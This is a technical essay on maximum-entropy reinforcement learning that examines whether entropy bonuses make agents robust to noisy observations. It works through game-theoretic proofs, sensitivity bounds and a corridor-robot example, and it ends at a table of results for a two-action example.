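# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and resistance to observation noise

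## Entropy bonuses, noisy observations and the claim that links them

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) reinforcement learning adds a bonus for acting randomly. Engineers use the bonus mostly because random behaviour helps an agent explore. The bonus also has a reputation for making agents robust, meaning that they keep working when conditions differ from those in training. Some researchers extend this claim to sensors, saying that an agent trained with the bonus should lose less performance when its sensor readings are noisy.

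In a simple example, a small wheeled robot drives down a corridor and has to stay near the centre line. Its state s is its true position and heading. At each time step it takes an action a, here a steering angle, and receives a reward r(s, a), a number that grows as the robot gets closer to the centre. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, though many algorithms multiply each reward by a factor γ, slightly below one, for each step of delay. A policy π is the robot's rule for acting, and π(a|s) is the probability that it chooses angle a in state s. A deterministic policy always chooses the same angle in the same state.

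Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) point out in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that some deterministic policy always reaches that maximum if the agent observes the true state. But the corridor robot observes only the reading from a position sensor, which is off by a centimetre or two and by a different amount each time.

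### The entropy bonus

Policy entropy measures how spread out the action probabilities are in a given state:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over the actions a.

When a policy chooses between two actions, its entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms) if both are equally likely, 0.33 if the split is 90–10, and zero if the choice is certain. For continuous actions such as steering angles, an integral replaces the sum. If the policy draws its angle from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the entropy depends only on the distribution's width, not its centre.

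The MaxEnt objective adds this quantity to the reward at every step. In the version that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, use, the policy maximises

E[ Σ r(s, a) + α H(π(·|s)) ], summed over the time steps.

The weight α is called the temperature, and setting it to zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning. Only its size relative to the rewards matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving α.

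The objective sums reward and entropy over the whole future, so the agent has a reason to seek states where it can act randomly later. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with older exploration schemes that raise entropy only at the current step. A MaxEnt robot may give up a little reward to drive where many steering angles are safe rather than along a narrow ledge where only one is.

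For a single decision, calculus gives the best policy exactly. Suppose each action a is worth Q(a). The agent chooses probabilities π(a), which must sum to one, to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a).

Differentiate with respect to π(a), with a multiplier λ for the constraint, and set the result to zero:

Q(a) − α log π(a) − α − λ = 0.

So log π(a) equals Q(a)/α plus a constant that is the same for every action, and therefore

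π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(Q(b)/α) over all actions b.

This is the Gibbs policy. The objective is concave, so the solution is the maximum, and its value there is α log Z.

Suppose steering left has a value of 1.0 for the robot and steering right has a value of 0.8. At α = 0.01, it steers right about twice in a billion decisions. It steers left 88% of the time at α = 0.1, 55% at α = 1, and only slightly more than half the time at α = 10. As α approaches zero, the policy becomes deterministic (unless two actions tie for best), and as α grows without limit, it becomes uniform.

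Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues proved that the same formula holds in a task with many steps if Q is replaced by the soft Q-value, which is the expected future reward plus future entropy bonuses after taking the action. The soft Q-value depends on the temperature α, so raising α can change which action ranks first as well as making the action probabilities more even.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives another way to picture the result. In a deterministic environment with α set to one, the optimal MaxEnt agent follows each possible path with probability proportional to the exponential of that path's total reward. It therefore spreads its choices over all the good paths and takes poor ones exponentially less often.

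### How SAC and PPO use entropy

Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), introduced by Haarnoja and colleagues in 2018, includes entropy in both its value estimates and its policy training. Two neural networks, the critics, estimate soft Q-values from a store of past experience, and the algorithm uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating. A third network, the actor, outputs the mean and width of a Gaussian over actions, and training pushes that Gaussian towards the Gibbs policy. The first version needed careful tuning. On a simulated four-legged walker, small rewards (in effect a high temperature) left the policy nearly uniform and unable to exploit what it had learned, while large rewards made it nearly deterministic and prone to settle on poor behaviour. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) replaced the hand-set temperature with an entropy target.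 The algorithm raises the temperature, α, when the policy is less random on average than the target and lowers it when the policy is more random. Users of modern SAC programs therefore usually choose an amount of entropy, and the temperature changes during training.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which does not require an entropy term. PPO collects a batch of experience, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and limits ("clips") the incentive to move any probability far in one update. Programmers often add an entropy term to keep the policy exploring. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) writes the full objective as the clipped term, minus a weighted error of the value estimates, plus a coefficient times the policy entropy. That coefficient acts like a temperature, but only at the states in the batch. This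 standard form uses only task reward to estimate how well an action turned out, so the robot is not rewarded for reaching places where it could act randomly later. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) makes the same distinction between entropy as a bonus in PPO and entropy as part of the objective in SAC.

Much of the literature on noise ignores this distinction. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), for instance, classify PPO with an entropy term as MaxEnt in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. PPO with the entropy coefficient at zero still learns a stochastic policy, though nothing keeps it stochastic, so a comparison "with and without entropy" in PPO is usually between two stochastic policies.

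### Noise in what the agent sees

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues describe observation noise with two equations. Let x be the true state, u the action and y what the agent observes:

x′ = F(x, u)

y = G(x) + ε, with ε drawn from a Gaussian of mean zero and variance σ².

F maps the true state to the next one, x′, and G gives the reading a perfect sensor would report. The noise directly affects only the observation y. It doesn't move the robot, but the robot steers using an inaccurate reading of its position. The policies in this model are memoryless, so they act only on the current observation. This is a real handicap, because a robot that used its last ten readings could average out much of the error, whatever its entropy temperature.

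Most experiments on the question use clean training, that is, training without observation noise and testing with it. To score the test, Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues use costs, as control engineers generally do, so lower is better. (In a cost problem the agent minimises cost minus α times entropy. Their paper prints a plus sign, which taken literally would punish randomness, although the text plainly intends to reward it.) Write J(clean) for a policy's expected total cost without noise and J(noisy) for the same policy's cost with it. Then

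excess loss = J(noisy) − J(clean)

relative excess loss = (J(noisy) − J(clean)) / J(clean).

Neither the excess risk under noise nor its rate includes the entropy bonus, which matters during training but not in the test. For tasks with rewards, excess loss is the drop in return.

Sensor error is one of four things that can go wrong, and papers on robustness move between them rather freely.

| What goes wrong | In the corridor | In the equations |
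|---|---|---|
| Observations | The sensor misreports the robot's position | y = G(x) + ε |
| Actions | The wheels turn a little more or less than commanded | x′ = F(x, u + η), where η is the error |
| Dynamics | The floor is wet, or a box stands in the way | a different F |
| Reward | The designer scored the wrong thing | a different r |

The difference between the first two matters because a change in training that makes the policy steer more gently could help against bad sensors and hurt against bad wheels. Suppose the robot steers back towards the centre at an angle k times its sensed offset. A sensor error of one centimetre becomes a steering error of k times one centimetre, so a small k reduces the effect of the noise and k = 0 removes it. An error in the wheels arrives after the rule has set the steering angle, and the robot then needs a reasonably large k to get back to the centre.

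Some of the most-cited support for MaxEnt robustness concerns the disturbances listed in the lower rows of the table. Eysenbach and Levine's theorems cover altered dynamics and rewards, and *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) tests agents with noise added to their actions.

Noise can also be random or worst-case. The Gaussian ε above is random: it does not depend on the robot's situation, and experimenters average the policy's performance over many draws. Worst-case analysis measures how well the policy performs when an adversary picks the most damaging error within some limit. A policy that handles random errors well on average can still steer the robot into the wall after one particular wrong reading.

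In sampled deployment, the robot draws a random action from its trained policy at each step, as it did in training. In mean-action deployment, it always takes the policy's average action. SAC's inventors used the mean action for their evaluations and found that it generally gave higher returns on the four-legged walker, though they warn that it need not be the action that maximises return. The practice continues in *OASIS* (2026), a robot-navigation system that trains SAC with sampled actions and evaluates it deterministically. When a robot uses the mean action, any benefit of the entropy bonus must come from how training changed that action, so the argument that randomness itself protects the robot at run time does not apply.

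### The claim and its history

The claim originally concerned perturbations and uncertain dynamics rather than sensor noise. In 2017 Haarnoja and colleagues suggested that an agent that has learned several ways to do a task would have "more options to recover from perturbations", and cited Brian Ziebart's 2010 thesis for robustness to uncertain dynamics. The first SAC paper, again citing Ziebart, called maximum-entropy policies "robust in the face of model and estimation errors". Later in 2018 the SAC team trained a small four-legged robot to walk on flat ground, and it then handled a slope, wooden blocks and steps that were not in its training. They credited this to robustness "due to entropy maximization at training time", but they report no robot trained without the bonus on the same obstacles, and the disturbance was to the terrain rather than the sensors. In 2021 Eysenbach and Levine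 wrote that earlier researchers had conjectured that MaxEnt methods are robust, but nobody had formally proved it.

Meanwhile, applied papers had begun to treat a broader version of the conjecture as background knowledge. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), on underwater vehicles, describes SAC as "known for its robustness to uncertainty" and as suited to problems where the agent sees only part of the state. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) refers to "robustness to noise and perturbation" without specifying what the noise affects. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) lists "improved robustness" alongside exploration as something the entropy term encourages.

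Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues state the claim explicitly for sensor noise. They report numerical evidence from chaotic systems that MaxEnt policies have a lower excess loss under observation noise, but add that the reasons for such robustness "are not yet well understood". Bista (2026) presents the claim as a rule of thumb in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, writing that a "deterministic policy can become brittle when the state estimate is noisy", whereas a stochastic one "can maintain controlled variability". Bista offers this as intuition in a passage about drones, without experimental support.

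Someone choosing a controller for a robot with a bad sensor wants to know which policy performs better under noise. Testing the claim by how much performance falls when noise is added can give a different answer. Suppose a policy trained without the entropy bonus has a loss of 10 on a clean sensor and 14 on a noisy one, and a policy trained with the bonus has losses of 20 and 22. The MaxEnt policy has half the excess loss (2 against 4) and a quarter of the relative excess loss (0.1 against 0.4), but it is still the worse choice for the robot because its loss on the noisy sensor is higher.

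At a high enough temperature, a policy can have almost no excess loss and still perform badly. A robot that steers uniformly at random, whatever its sensor reading, has zero excess loss, but it will hit the wall. Less extreme versions of this problem are a practical concern. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) accepts that the bonus improves robustness but shows that it can make training fail on tasks that need precise actions. The bonus also helps exploration, so a MaxEnt agent may learn the task better and then perform better under noise, even if it loses more performance to the noise than an agent trained without the bonus.

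## Proofs that an entropy bonus guards against a hidden adversary

The formal argument that MaxEnt RL is robust comes from game theory. An agent that maximises reward plus entropy also maximises its worst-case reward when an imaginary adversary can alter the rewards. Eysenbach and Levine extended this result to altered dynamics. Neither result deals directly with sensors, so each applies to observation noise only if the noise has the same effect as a change the adversary could have made.

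### The game behind the bonus

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the game with two actions that give rewards of 2 and 1. In the corridor, suppose the robot is left of the centre line, where turning right earns 2 and turning left earns 1. The robot commits to its action probabilities π(a). The adversary then sees these probabilities and replaces each reward r(a) with an altered reward r̃(a) to minimise the robot's expected reward.

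The adversary needs some limit, or it would subtract a million from everything. Write Δ(a) = r(a) − r̃(a) for the cut in the reward of action a, and n for the number of actions. The limit is

(1/n) Σ exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1, summed over the actions.

If the adversary changes nothing, every Δ is zero and the left side equals 1. Cutting one reward pushes it above 1, so the adversary has to raise another reward to compensate. Because of the exponential, a deep cut requires far more compensation than a shallow one.

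To find the adversary's best move, define q(a) = exp(Δ(a)/α)/n. These numbers are all positive, and the limit says that they sum to at most one. Since Δ(a) = α log q(a) + α log n, the robot's expected altered reward is

Σ π(a) r̃(a) = Σ π(a) r(a) − α Σ π(a) log q(a) − α log n.

The adversary therefore wants Σ π(a) log q(a) to be as large as possible. Because log x never exceeds x − 1,

Σ π(a) log(q(a)/π(a)) ≤ Σ (q(a) − π(a)) ≤ 0.

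So Σ π(a) log q(a) can't exceed Σ π(a) log π(a), and it reaches that value when q = π. The worst-case reward is then

r̃(a) = r(a) − α log π(a) − α log n,

and the robot's expected reward under it is

Σ π(a) r(a) + α H(π) − α log n.

This is the MaxEnt objective minus a constant that is the same for every policy, so the Gibbs policy, which maximises the MaxEnt objective, also has the best worst case. With α = 1, the corridor example works out as follows.

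| Policy | Chance of turning right | Expected reward, unaltered | Expected reward, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| Gibbs policy | 0.73 | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Even split | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

If the robot always turns right, the adversary cuts the reward for right turns and compensates by greatly raising the reward for left turns, which the robot never takes. If the robot follows the Gibbs policy, the adversary cuts the reward for a right turn from 2 to 1.62 and has to raise the reward for a left turn from 1 to 1.62.

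The two altered rewards are equal for a general reason. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) proved that in any single decision of this kind, the adversary's best strategy leaves the agent indifferent between its actions, as at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing only its own strategy. The adversary in that paper faces an exponential penalty instead of a fixed limit. The agent is penalised for departing from a reference policy (relative-entropy regularisation), and the entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference policy is uniform.

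Raising the temperature α gives the adversary more freedom, so the guarantee covers more situations but the guaranteed reward is lower. When α is close to zero, the adversary can hardly cut any reward. When α is very large, almost the only requirement is that the average reward over the actions does not fall. In the corridor example, the Gibbs policy's worst case drops from 1.93 at α = 0.1 to 1.62 at α = 1 and 1.51 at α = 10.

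### Earlier and later versions of the result

The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, studied a forecaster who states probabilities q for an outcome and loses −log q(x) if outcome x occurs. The forecaster knows only that the true distribution belongs to some family, and Nature picks the member that gives the forecaster the highest expected loss. Under broad conditions, the forecaster minimizes this worst-case loss by choosing the member of the family with the highest entropy. For a die whose average roll is 3.5, the forecaster assigns probability one sixth to each face, and the expected loss is log 6 however the die is loaded. Grünwald and Dawid trace this log-loss result to work by Flemming Topsøe in 1979. In their game, Nature chooses the distribution of outcomes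 but does not corrupt the forecaster's information.

Eysenbach and Levine describe their theorem on rewards as a simple extension of that paper and of later work by Ziebart and colleagues. The theorem covers tasks with many steps, provided rewards are finite and the policy gives every action some probability in every state. The limit on the adversary applies on average over a run, so it can save its changes for the states the robot visits most.

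Eysenbach and Levine limit the sum of the exponentials, whereas the derivation above limits the average, so their version drops the constant α log n. The best policy stays the same, but the robust set (the collection of altered rewards that the guarantee covers) changes a good deal. In the corridor example, both worst-case rewards become 2.31, which is higher than the originals. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, point out that an adversary under this limit can only raise rewards, and that even the original reward lies outside the set. The missing constant also explains why Eysenbach and Levine found, to their surprise, that the set shrinks as the temperature rises. Restoring a uniform reference policy makes the set contain the original reward and grow with temperature.

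Brekelmans and colleagues also extended the indifference result to multi-step tasks by replacing an action's immediate reward with its long-run value. In a small grid world, their agent earned 5 for reaching a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. A regularised policy hedges against the worst-case change to the rewards. Next to the pill, this change lowers the reward for moving towards the pill and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

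An adversary can also have a budget ε beyond the basic limit. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula, in which the guaranteed return falls by ε, and notes that earlier formulations left out either the temperature or this budget. Omitting the budget is harmless for altered rewards, since subtracting a constant doesn't change how policies rank, but it matters more in the theorem about dynamics.

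### From altered rewards to altered dynamics

Suppose the adversary changes how the world responds to actions by replacing the original dynamics p(s′|s, a), which give the probability of each next state s′, with p̃(s′|s, a). Eysenbach and Levine turn this into the reward game in two steps, for a task of T time steps with positive rewards and α = 1.

They begin by expressing the return under p̃ as a reweighted average over runs under p. Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms) twice gives

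log(return under p̃) ≥ E[ Σ (1/T) log r(s, a) − Σ log(p/p̃) ] + log T,

where the expectation is over runs in the original dynamics. The term log(p/p̃) now behaves like the cut Δ in the reward game. They then play that game over pairs consisting of an action and a next state, and the resulting bonus is the entropy of the pair, which equals the policy entropy plus the entropy of the dynamics. The theorem reads

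worst-case return ≥ exp( J(π; p, r̄) + log T ), with r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(s′|s, a).

Here J is the ordinary MaxEnt objective in the original dynamics, but with the "pessimistic" reward r̄ in place of r. The guarantee covers every p̃ for which the expected sum over the run of log Σ p(s′|s, a)/p̃(s′|s, a) stays within a budget ε, where the inner sum runs over all actions and next states. (Integrals replace sums for continuous quantities.)

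According to the paper, MaxEnt training is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. To protect a reward r, the designer has to train on the pessimistic reward r̄, which contains log r. Training on an ordinary reward ρ instead gives a guarantee about a reward proportional to exp(Tρ), if the dynamics are equally random everywhere. In a run of 100 steps, a difference of 0.1 in ρ becomes a factor of about 22,000 in the protected reward. The pessimistic reward also contains the entropy of the dynamics, which designers can ignore if it is constant but otherwise have to estimate from a model.

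Omitting the budget ε makes the published bound fail even in a simple example. In a one-step task with two equally likely actions, two equally likely next states and a reward of 1 whatever happens, the return is 1 under any dynamics, or 1.69 with the entropy bonus included. The theorem gives a lower bound of exp(log 2 + log 2) = 4. The robust set is empty unless ε is at least log 4, and subtracting log 4 inside the exponential lowers the bound to 1, which is correct. The derivation works with ε subtracted, and the comparable bound of Ashlag and colleagues does subtract it.

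This correction weakens a popular reading of the theorem. Eysenbach and Levine prove, for discrete actions, that ε is at least T times the average policy entropy, and conclude that a higher temperature enlarges the robust set. But J includes the same entropy term, and subtracting ε from J cancels it. The extra entropy therefore enlarges the set without raising the return that the theorem guarantees over it.

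Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their robust set differs from the ones control engineers normally use, and that MaxEnt training may not be robust to those sets. They also stress that the protection appears only at fairly large entropy coefficients.

### Whether sensor noise is one of the adversary's moves

All of these theorems assume that the agent sees the true state. With a noisy sensor, the robot applies its policy to the reading s + ε (ε now means sensor error again), so its effective action probabilities in the true state s are

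π̃(a|s) = E[ π(a|s + ε) ], averaged over the sensor error.

Only this link between state and action changes.

Suppose the corridor robot keeps its Gibbs policy and the rewards are mirrored on the other side of the line, so that a left turn there earns a reward of 2. Suppose also that the sensor reports the wrong side 30% of the time. When the robot is on the left, it now turns right with probability 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.269 = 0.592. Its expected reward drops from 1.73 to 1.59, which is below the 1.62 that the reward game guaranteed. The guarantee is still true, but it covers changes to the rewards, and this sensor does more harm than any permitted change to the rewards could.

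For a fixed policy, altered dynamics can reproduce the effect of sensor noise on where the robot goes. With an accurate sensor, a slippery floor that turns 19% of the robot's right turns into left turns would send it to the same places with the same probabilities as the noisy sensor does. But the floor doesn't reproduce the rewards if they depend on the chosen action, because the robot still chooses to turn right 73% of the time and still earns 1.73. To imitate the noise fully, the adversary has to alter the rewards too. A corollary by Eysenbach and Levine allows both changes together, so this alone doesn't rule out their theory, but both changes have to fall inside their robust sets.

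Nothing ensures that they do. If a right turn always leads back to the line and a left turn always leads to the wall, the slippery floor uses 0.80 of the budget at each step, and even the unaltered floor uses 0.69. The policy entropy is 0.58, so the proven minimum budget is too small for either floor.

The set also ranks sensors strangely. Consider a robot whose next position is Gaussian and whose steering is proportional to its reading. Gaussian sensor noise then adds variance to the next position. Call the added variance v, as a fraction of the variance already there. If positions can lie anywhere on a line, the cost per step is, up to a constant,

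log( (1 + v) √(2π/v) ).

This is 1.61 for v = 1 and 3.23 for v = 0.01, and grows without limit as v goes to zero. An almost perfect sensor can therefore fall outside the set while a much worse one falls inside. The underlying reason, which Eysenbach and Levine note in an appendix, is that an adversary who keeps the variance unchanged incurs an infinite penalty.

Many of the systems that researchers use to study sensor noise fail a more basic condition of the theorem, which is that the entropy of the next state must be finite. In a system with continuous states and deterministic dynamics, such as x′ = F(x, u), the next state is a single point, so its entropy is minus infinity. The pessimistic reward is then also minus infinity, and the theorem guarantees only that the return is at least zero, which is already true of any task with positive rewards.

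### Why no entropy bonus can equal the loss from noise

Ashlag and colleagues prove a more general limit. They ask whether any regulariser Ω(π, P), meaning a term that depends only on the policy π and the original dynamics P, could satisfy

worst-case return over altered dynamics = ordinary return + Ω(π, P)

for every reward function. The policy entropy is one such term. Their answer is no, unless Ω is zero everywhere, and the proof takes a few lines. Let every action in every state pay the same reward c. The return is then the same under all dynamics, so the worst case equals the ordinary return and Ω must be zero. Since Ω doesn't depend on the reward, it must be zero for every other reward as well.

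This argument does not apply to the reward game, because the adversary there can change a constant reward. Altered dynamics and sensor noise cannot. Ashlag and colleagues do not discuss sensors here, but their proof extends to them with almost no change. If every action gives the same reward c, a robot receives as much reward with a useless sensor reading as with a perfect one, so the noise causes no loss. Therefore, no term that ignores the reward can equal the loss from sensor noise, whether that loss is the worst case or the average over random errors, even if the term depends on the noise level.

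The corridor robot's policy has an entropy of 0.58, and the bad sensor lowers its expected reward by 0.14. If the rewards double and the policy stays the same, the loss doubles while the entropy stays at 0.58. If each turn earns a reward of 1.5, the loss disappears.

The theorem shows that the MaxEnt objective is not equivalent to a worst-case return over dynamics or sensors. It does not rule out a benefit from MaxEnt training, because the trained policy depends on the reward through the soft Q-values and could still happen to cope well with noise.

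A second theorem from Ashlag and colleagues shows that entropy regularisation can also worsen tail risk. They measure tail risk by the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst runs, up to a chosen fraction of the total. For any temperature and any such fraction, they construct a task in which the entropy-regularised policy does worse on this measure than the ordinary optimal policy by an arbitrarily large margin.

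In the construction, the agent chooses between a safe option and a gamble with almost the same expected return. For example, the safe option could always return 10, while the gamble returns −100 one time in ten and about 22.2 otherwise, for an average of 9.99. An ordinary agent always takes the safe option. Because the averages differ by only 0.01, a MaxEnt agent at α = 1 takes the gamble in nearly half of its runs. About 5% of its runs then end at −100, and the average over its worst 5% is about −99, against 10 for the ordinary agent. This gap grows without limit as the bad outcome gets worse and the good one improves to keep the average fixed. The bonus rewards random choice regardless of how widely the returns vary. No sensor fails in this example, but for a robot whose main danger is a rare crash, the result undercuts any general claim that entropy makes a policy safer.

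### What a lower bound can still do

Defenders of the theory can reply that a guarantee doesn't have to be exact to be useful. If training raises a lower bound on the worst-case return, the agent benefits even when the true worst case is well above that bound. Ashlag and colleagues accept this. They prove their own lower bound for altered dynamics, using a bonus for state entropy, which rewards an agent for spreading its visits over many states. Adding a policy-entropy bonus at the same temperature leaves their robust set unchanged and loosens the bound. However, they do not claim the bound is tight, and they say policy entropy may still help in some settings, as it often did in their experiments.

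The opening step of Eysenbach and Levine's proof even gives a lower bound for sensor noise, although they don't use it that way. For a memoryless policy, independent sensor errors and a positive total reward R, reweighting the runs by their action probabilities gives

return with noise ≥ exp( E[log R] − E[ Σ D(s) ] ), where D(s) = Σ π(a|s) log( π(a|s)/π̃(a|s) ).

Both expectations are over runs with a clean sensor, and D(s) measures how far the noise shifts the action probabilities in state s. The dynamics cancel, so this bound applies to deterministic systems too. For the corridor robot it gives 1.592, almost exactly the true value.

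Policy entropy does not appear in this bound, but the policy's randomness can still affect it. If the policy is a Gaussian of fixed width w, and a sensor error moves its centre by m, then D(s) is at most the average of m²/(2w²). A wider Gaussian makes this term smaller, but it may also lower E[log R] by adding noise to good actions. The term is also small, at any width, if the policy's centre barely moves when the reading changes. Some researchers have tried to prove that a higher temperature produces such policies.

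## Proofs that a higher temperature makes actions less sensitive to observations

The Gibbs policy divides every Q-value by the temperature α before taking exponentials, so a given change in Q changes the action probabilities less when α is high. This leads to a short proof that a policy with a higher temperature reacts less to incorrect observations. Proving a result about performance is harder, because the policy also reacts less to correct observations.

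### How far a wrong reading can shift the policy

Suppose the robot is in state s but its sensor reports o, at a distance d from s. Suppose also that Q has limited steepness L, meaning that for every action a,

|Q(o, a) − Q(s, a)| ≤ L d.

The Gibbs formula gives

log π(a|o) − log π(a|s) = [Q(o, a) − Q(s, a)]/α − [log Z(o) − log Z(s)].

The first bracket contributes at most Ld/α. Z is a sum of exponentials, and the wrong reading multiplies each of them by a factor between exp(−Ld/α) and exp(Ld/α), so log Z also changes by at most Ld/α. Therefore

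|log π(a|o) − log π(a|s)| ≤ 2Ld/α.

If Ld is 0.2, the error can make an action at most 1.49 times as likely when α is 1, and at most 55 times as likely when α is 0.1. The full factor of 2 in the exponent is needed only for an action that the policy almost never takes, when that action's value rises by Ld and all the other values fall by Ld.

For common actions, the total variation distance (TV) is more informative. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities, so a TV of 0.1 means that a tenth of the probability has moved to other actions. Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, proved a bound of this kind for networks of interacting agents, where the change is in some agent's state rather than in a sensor reading. In the notation used here, it is

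TV(π(·|s), π(·|o)) ≤ min{1, Ld/(2α)}.

*Tracking Drift* (2026) gives a short proof of the underlying fact. Differentiating the Gibbs formula shows that a small change h(a) in the Q-values moves the probabilities by a total of E|h − E[h]|/α, where the averages are over the policy's own actions. If h lies between −Ld and Ld, this total is at most Ld/α, so TV, which is half the total, is at most Ld/(2α). The bound is tight for two equally likely actions. When one action is far more likely than the rest, a small error hardly moves the policy at any temperature. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) found the same constant of one half when the changes in Q/α and in the probabilities are measured in the same norm. Earlier work had usually assumed a constant of one.

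The policy depends only on the differences between the actions' values. If a reading makes the robot seem further from the centre line than it is, and this lowers the value of every steering angle equally, the policy doesn't change. L can therefore overestimate how much the robot will react.

### Whether raising the temperature makes Q steeper

The soft Q-value depends on α, so its steepness L might too. If L grew in proportion to α, the bound would not show that a higher temperature makes actions less sensitive to observations. In well-behaved tasks, L does not grow with α.

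Suppose the reward changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance, and the same action taken from two states a distance d apart leads to states at most κd apart. The soft value of a state is α log Z, and the argument above shows that it changes by at most Ld, with α cancelling. The steepness of Q then has to satisfy L ≤ ℓ + γκL, where γ is the discount factor, so

L ≤ ℓ/(1 − γκ), provided that γκ is below one.

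*Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) studies games with very many players, each affected by how the whole population is distributed over the states. It proves upper bounds on how sensitive soft Q and the policy are to that distribution. The bound for soft Q does not depend on the temperature α, while the bound for the policy is proportional to 1/α. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on language models, has a comparable result for changes in the reward. With an entropy bonus, the best policy is unique and changes gradually, whereas without one, two actions can tie and a tiny change in reward can switch the best policy from one to the other. Neither paper is about observation noise, but both proofs use the same smoothness of the Gibbs formula.

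The condition on κ is restrictive. In the corridor, two robots that start a centimetre apart and steer identically stay about a centimetre apart, so κ is about 1 and L can reach 100ℓ at γ = 0.99. In a chaotic system, nearby states move apart, and the argument gives no limit on L once γκ reaches 1. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues' numerical evidence for lower excess loss comes from chaotic systems, where this explanation is weakest.

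### From shifted actions to lost return

Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, supply the link to performance. They study the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which an adversary replaces each reading with any other from an allowed set B(s) around the true state s. Write V(s) for a policy's expected discounted return from state s with accurate readings, and Ṽ(s) for its return against the most damaging adversary. Their theorem states that

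max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ C × max over s and over o in B(s) of TV(π(·|s), π(·|o)),

where C = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] R_max and R_max is the largest absolute reward. Returns here exclude the entropy bonus. Unlike the game-theoretic results for MaxEnt training, this theorem deals directly with wrong observations, and it holds for any memoryless policy, however the designer trained it.

The published constant is slightly too small. The proof uses a bound from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) on the difference between two policies' returns, but omits a factor of 1/(1−γ) from one term. Restoring it gives C = 2R_max/(1−γ)². A small example with γ = 0.5 shows that the correction is needed. The robot receives a reward of 1 per step until its first mistake and −1 per step from then on. With accurate readings it never makes a mistake, and its return is 2. If wrong readings cause a mistake 10%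 of the time, its return is 1.27. The loss of 0.73 exceeds the published limit of 0.6 but not the corrected limit of 0.8. At γ = 0.99 the two constants differ by only 1%, so the error has little practical importance. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) repeats the published constant.

Combining the corrected theorem with the bound on TV gives, for a Gibbs policy and sensor errors no larger than d,

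loss of return ≤ R_max L d / (α(1−γ)²).

If the errors are random and independent at each step, the average size of an error can replace d, so the bound can be used for Gaussian noise. The bound on the loss falls as α rises, so the proof connects temperature, sensor error and performance as the popular claim suggests.

The factor 1/(1−γ)² makes the theorem less useful. No policy can lose more than 2R_max/(1−γ), the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so the theorem improves on that maximum only when the error shifts the action probabilities by less than 1−γ. At γ = 0.99 this is one percentage point, which the bound on TV guarantees only if α is above 50Ld.

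At such a high temperature, the policy is almost indifferent between any two actions whose order the sensor error can reverse. The error changes each action's value by at most Ld, so it can reverse the order only if their true values differ by at most 2Ld. At α = 50Ld, the robot then prefers the better action by at most 51 to 49. A robot can lose little return to noise even at a much lower temperature, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

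The theorem also suggests a more direct remedy than raising the temperature. Pedley and colleagues describe adding a penalty to PPO's training objective. At each state the robot visits, the algorithm looks for the allowed sensor reading that would change the action distribution most and penalises the size of that change. A policy trained this way can be nearly deterministic and still insensitive to allowed changes in the sensor reading.

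### Two actions and an unreliable reading

An example with a single decision shows that a policy can be less sensitive to observations without performing well. A robot chooses between two actions with rewards +s and −s. The true value of s is 0.1, so the first action is better. The sensor reads 0.3 or −0.1 with equal probability, so its average error is zero.

If the robot treats the reading o as the truth, its Gibbs policy picks the first action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2o/α)). Its expected reward is 0.1 × tanh(o/α), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Averaging over the two readings gives these results.

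| Temperature | Reward, accurate sensor | Reward, noisy sensor | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0.1000 | 0 | 0.1000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0762 | 0.0117 | 0.0645 |
| 0.24 | 0.0394 | 0.0227 | 0.0167 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0096 | 0.0004 |

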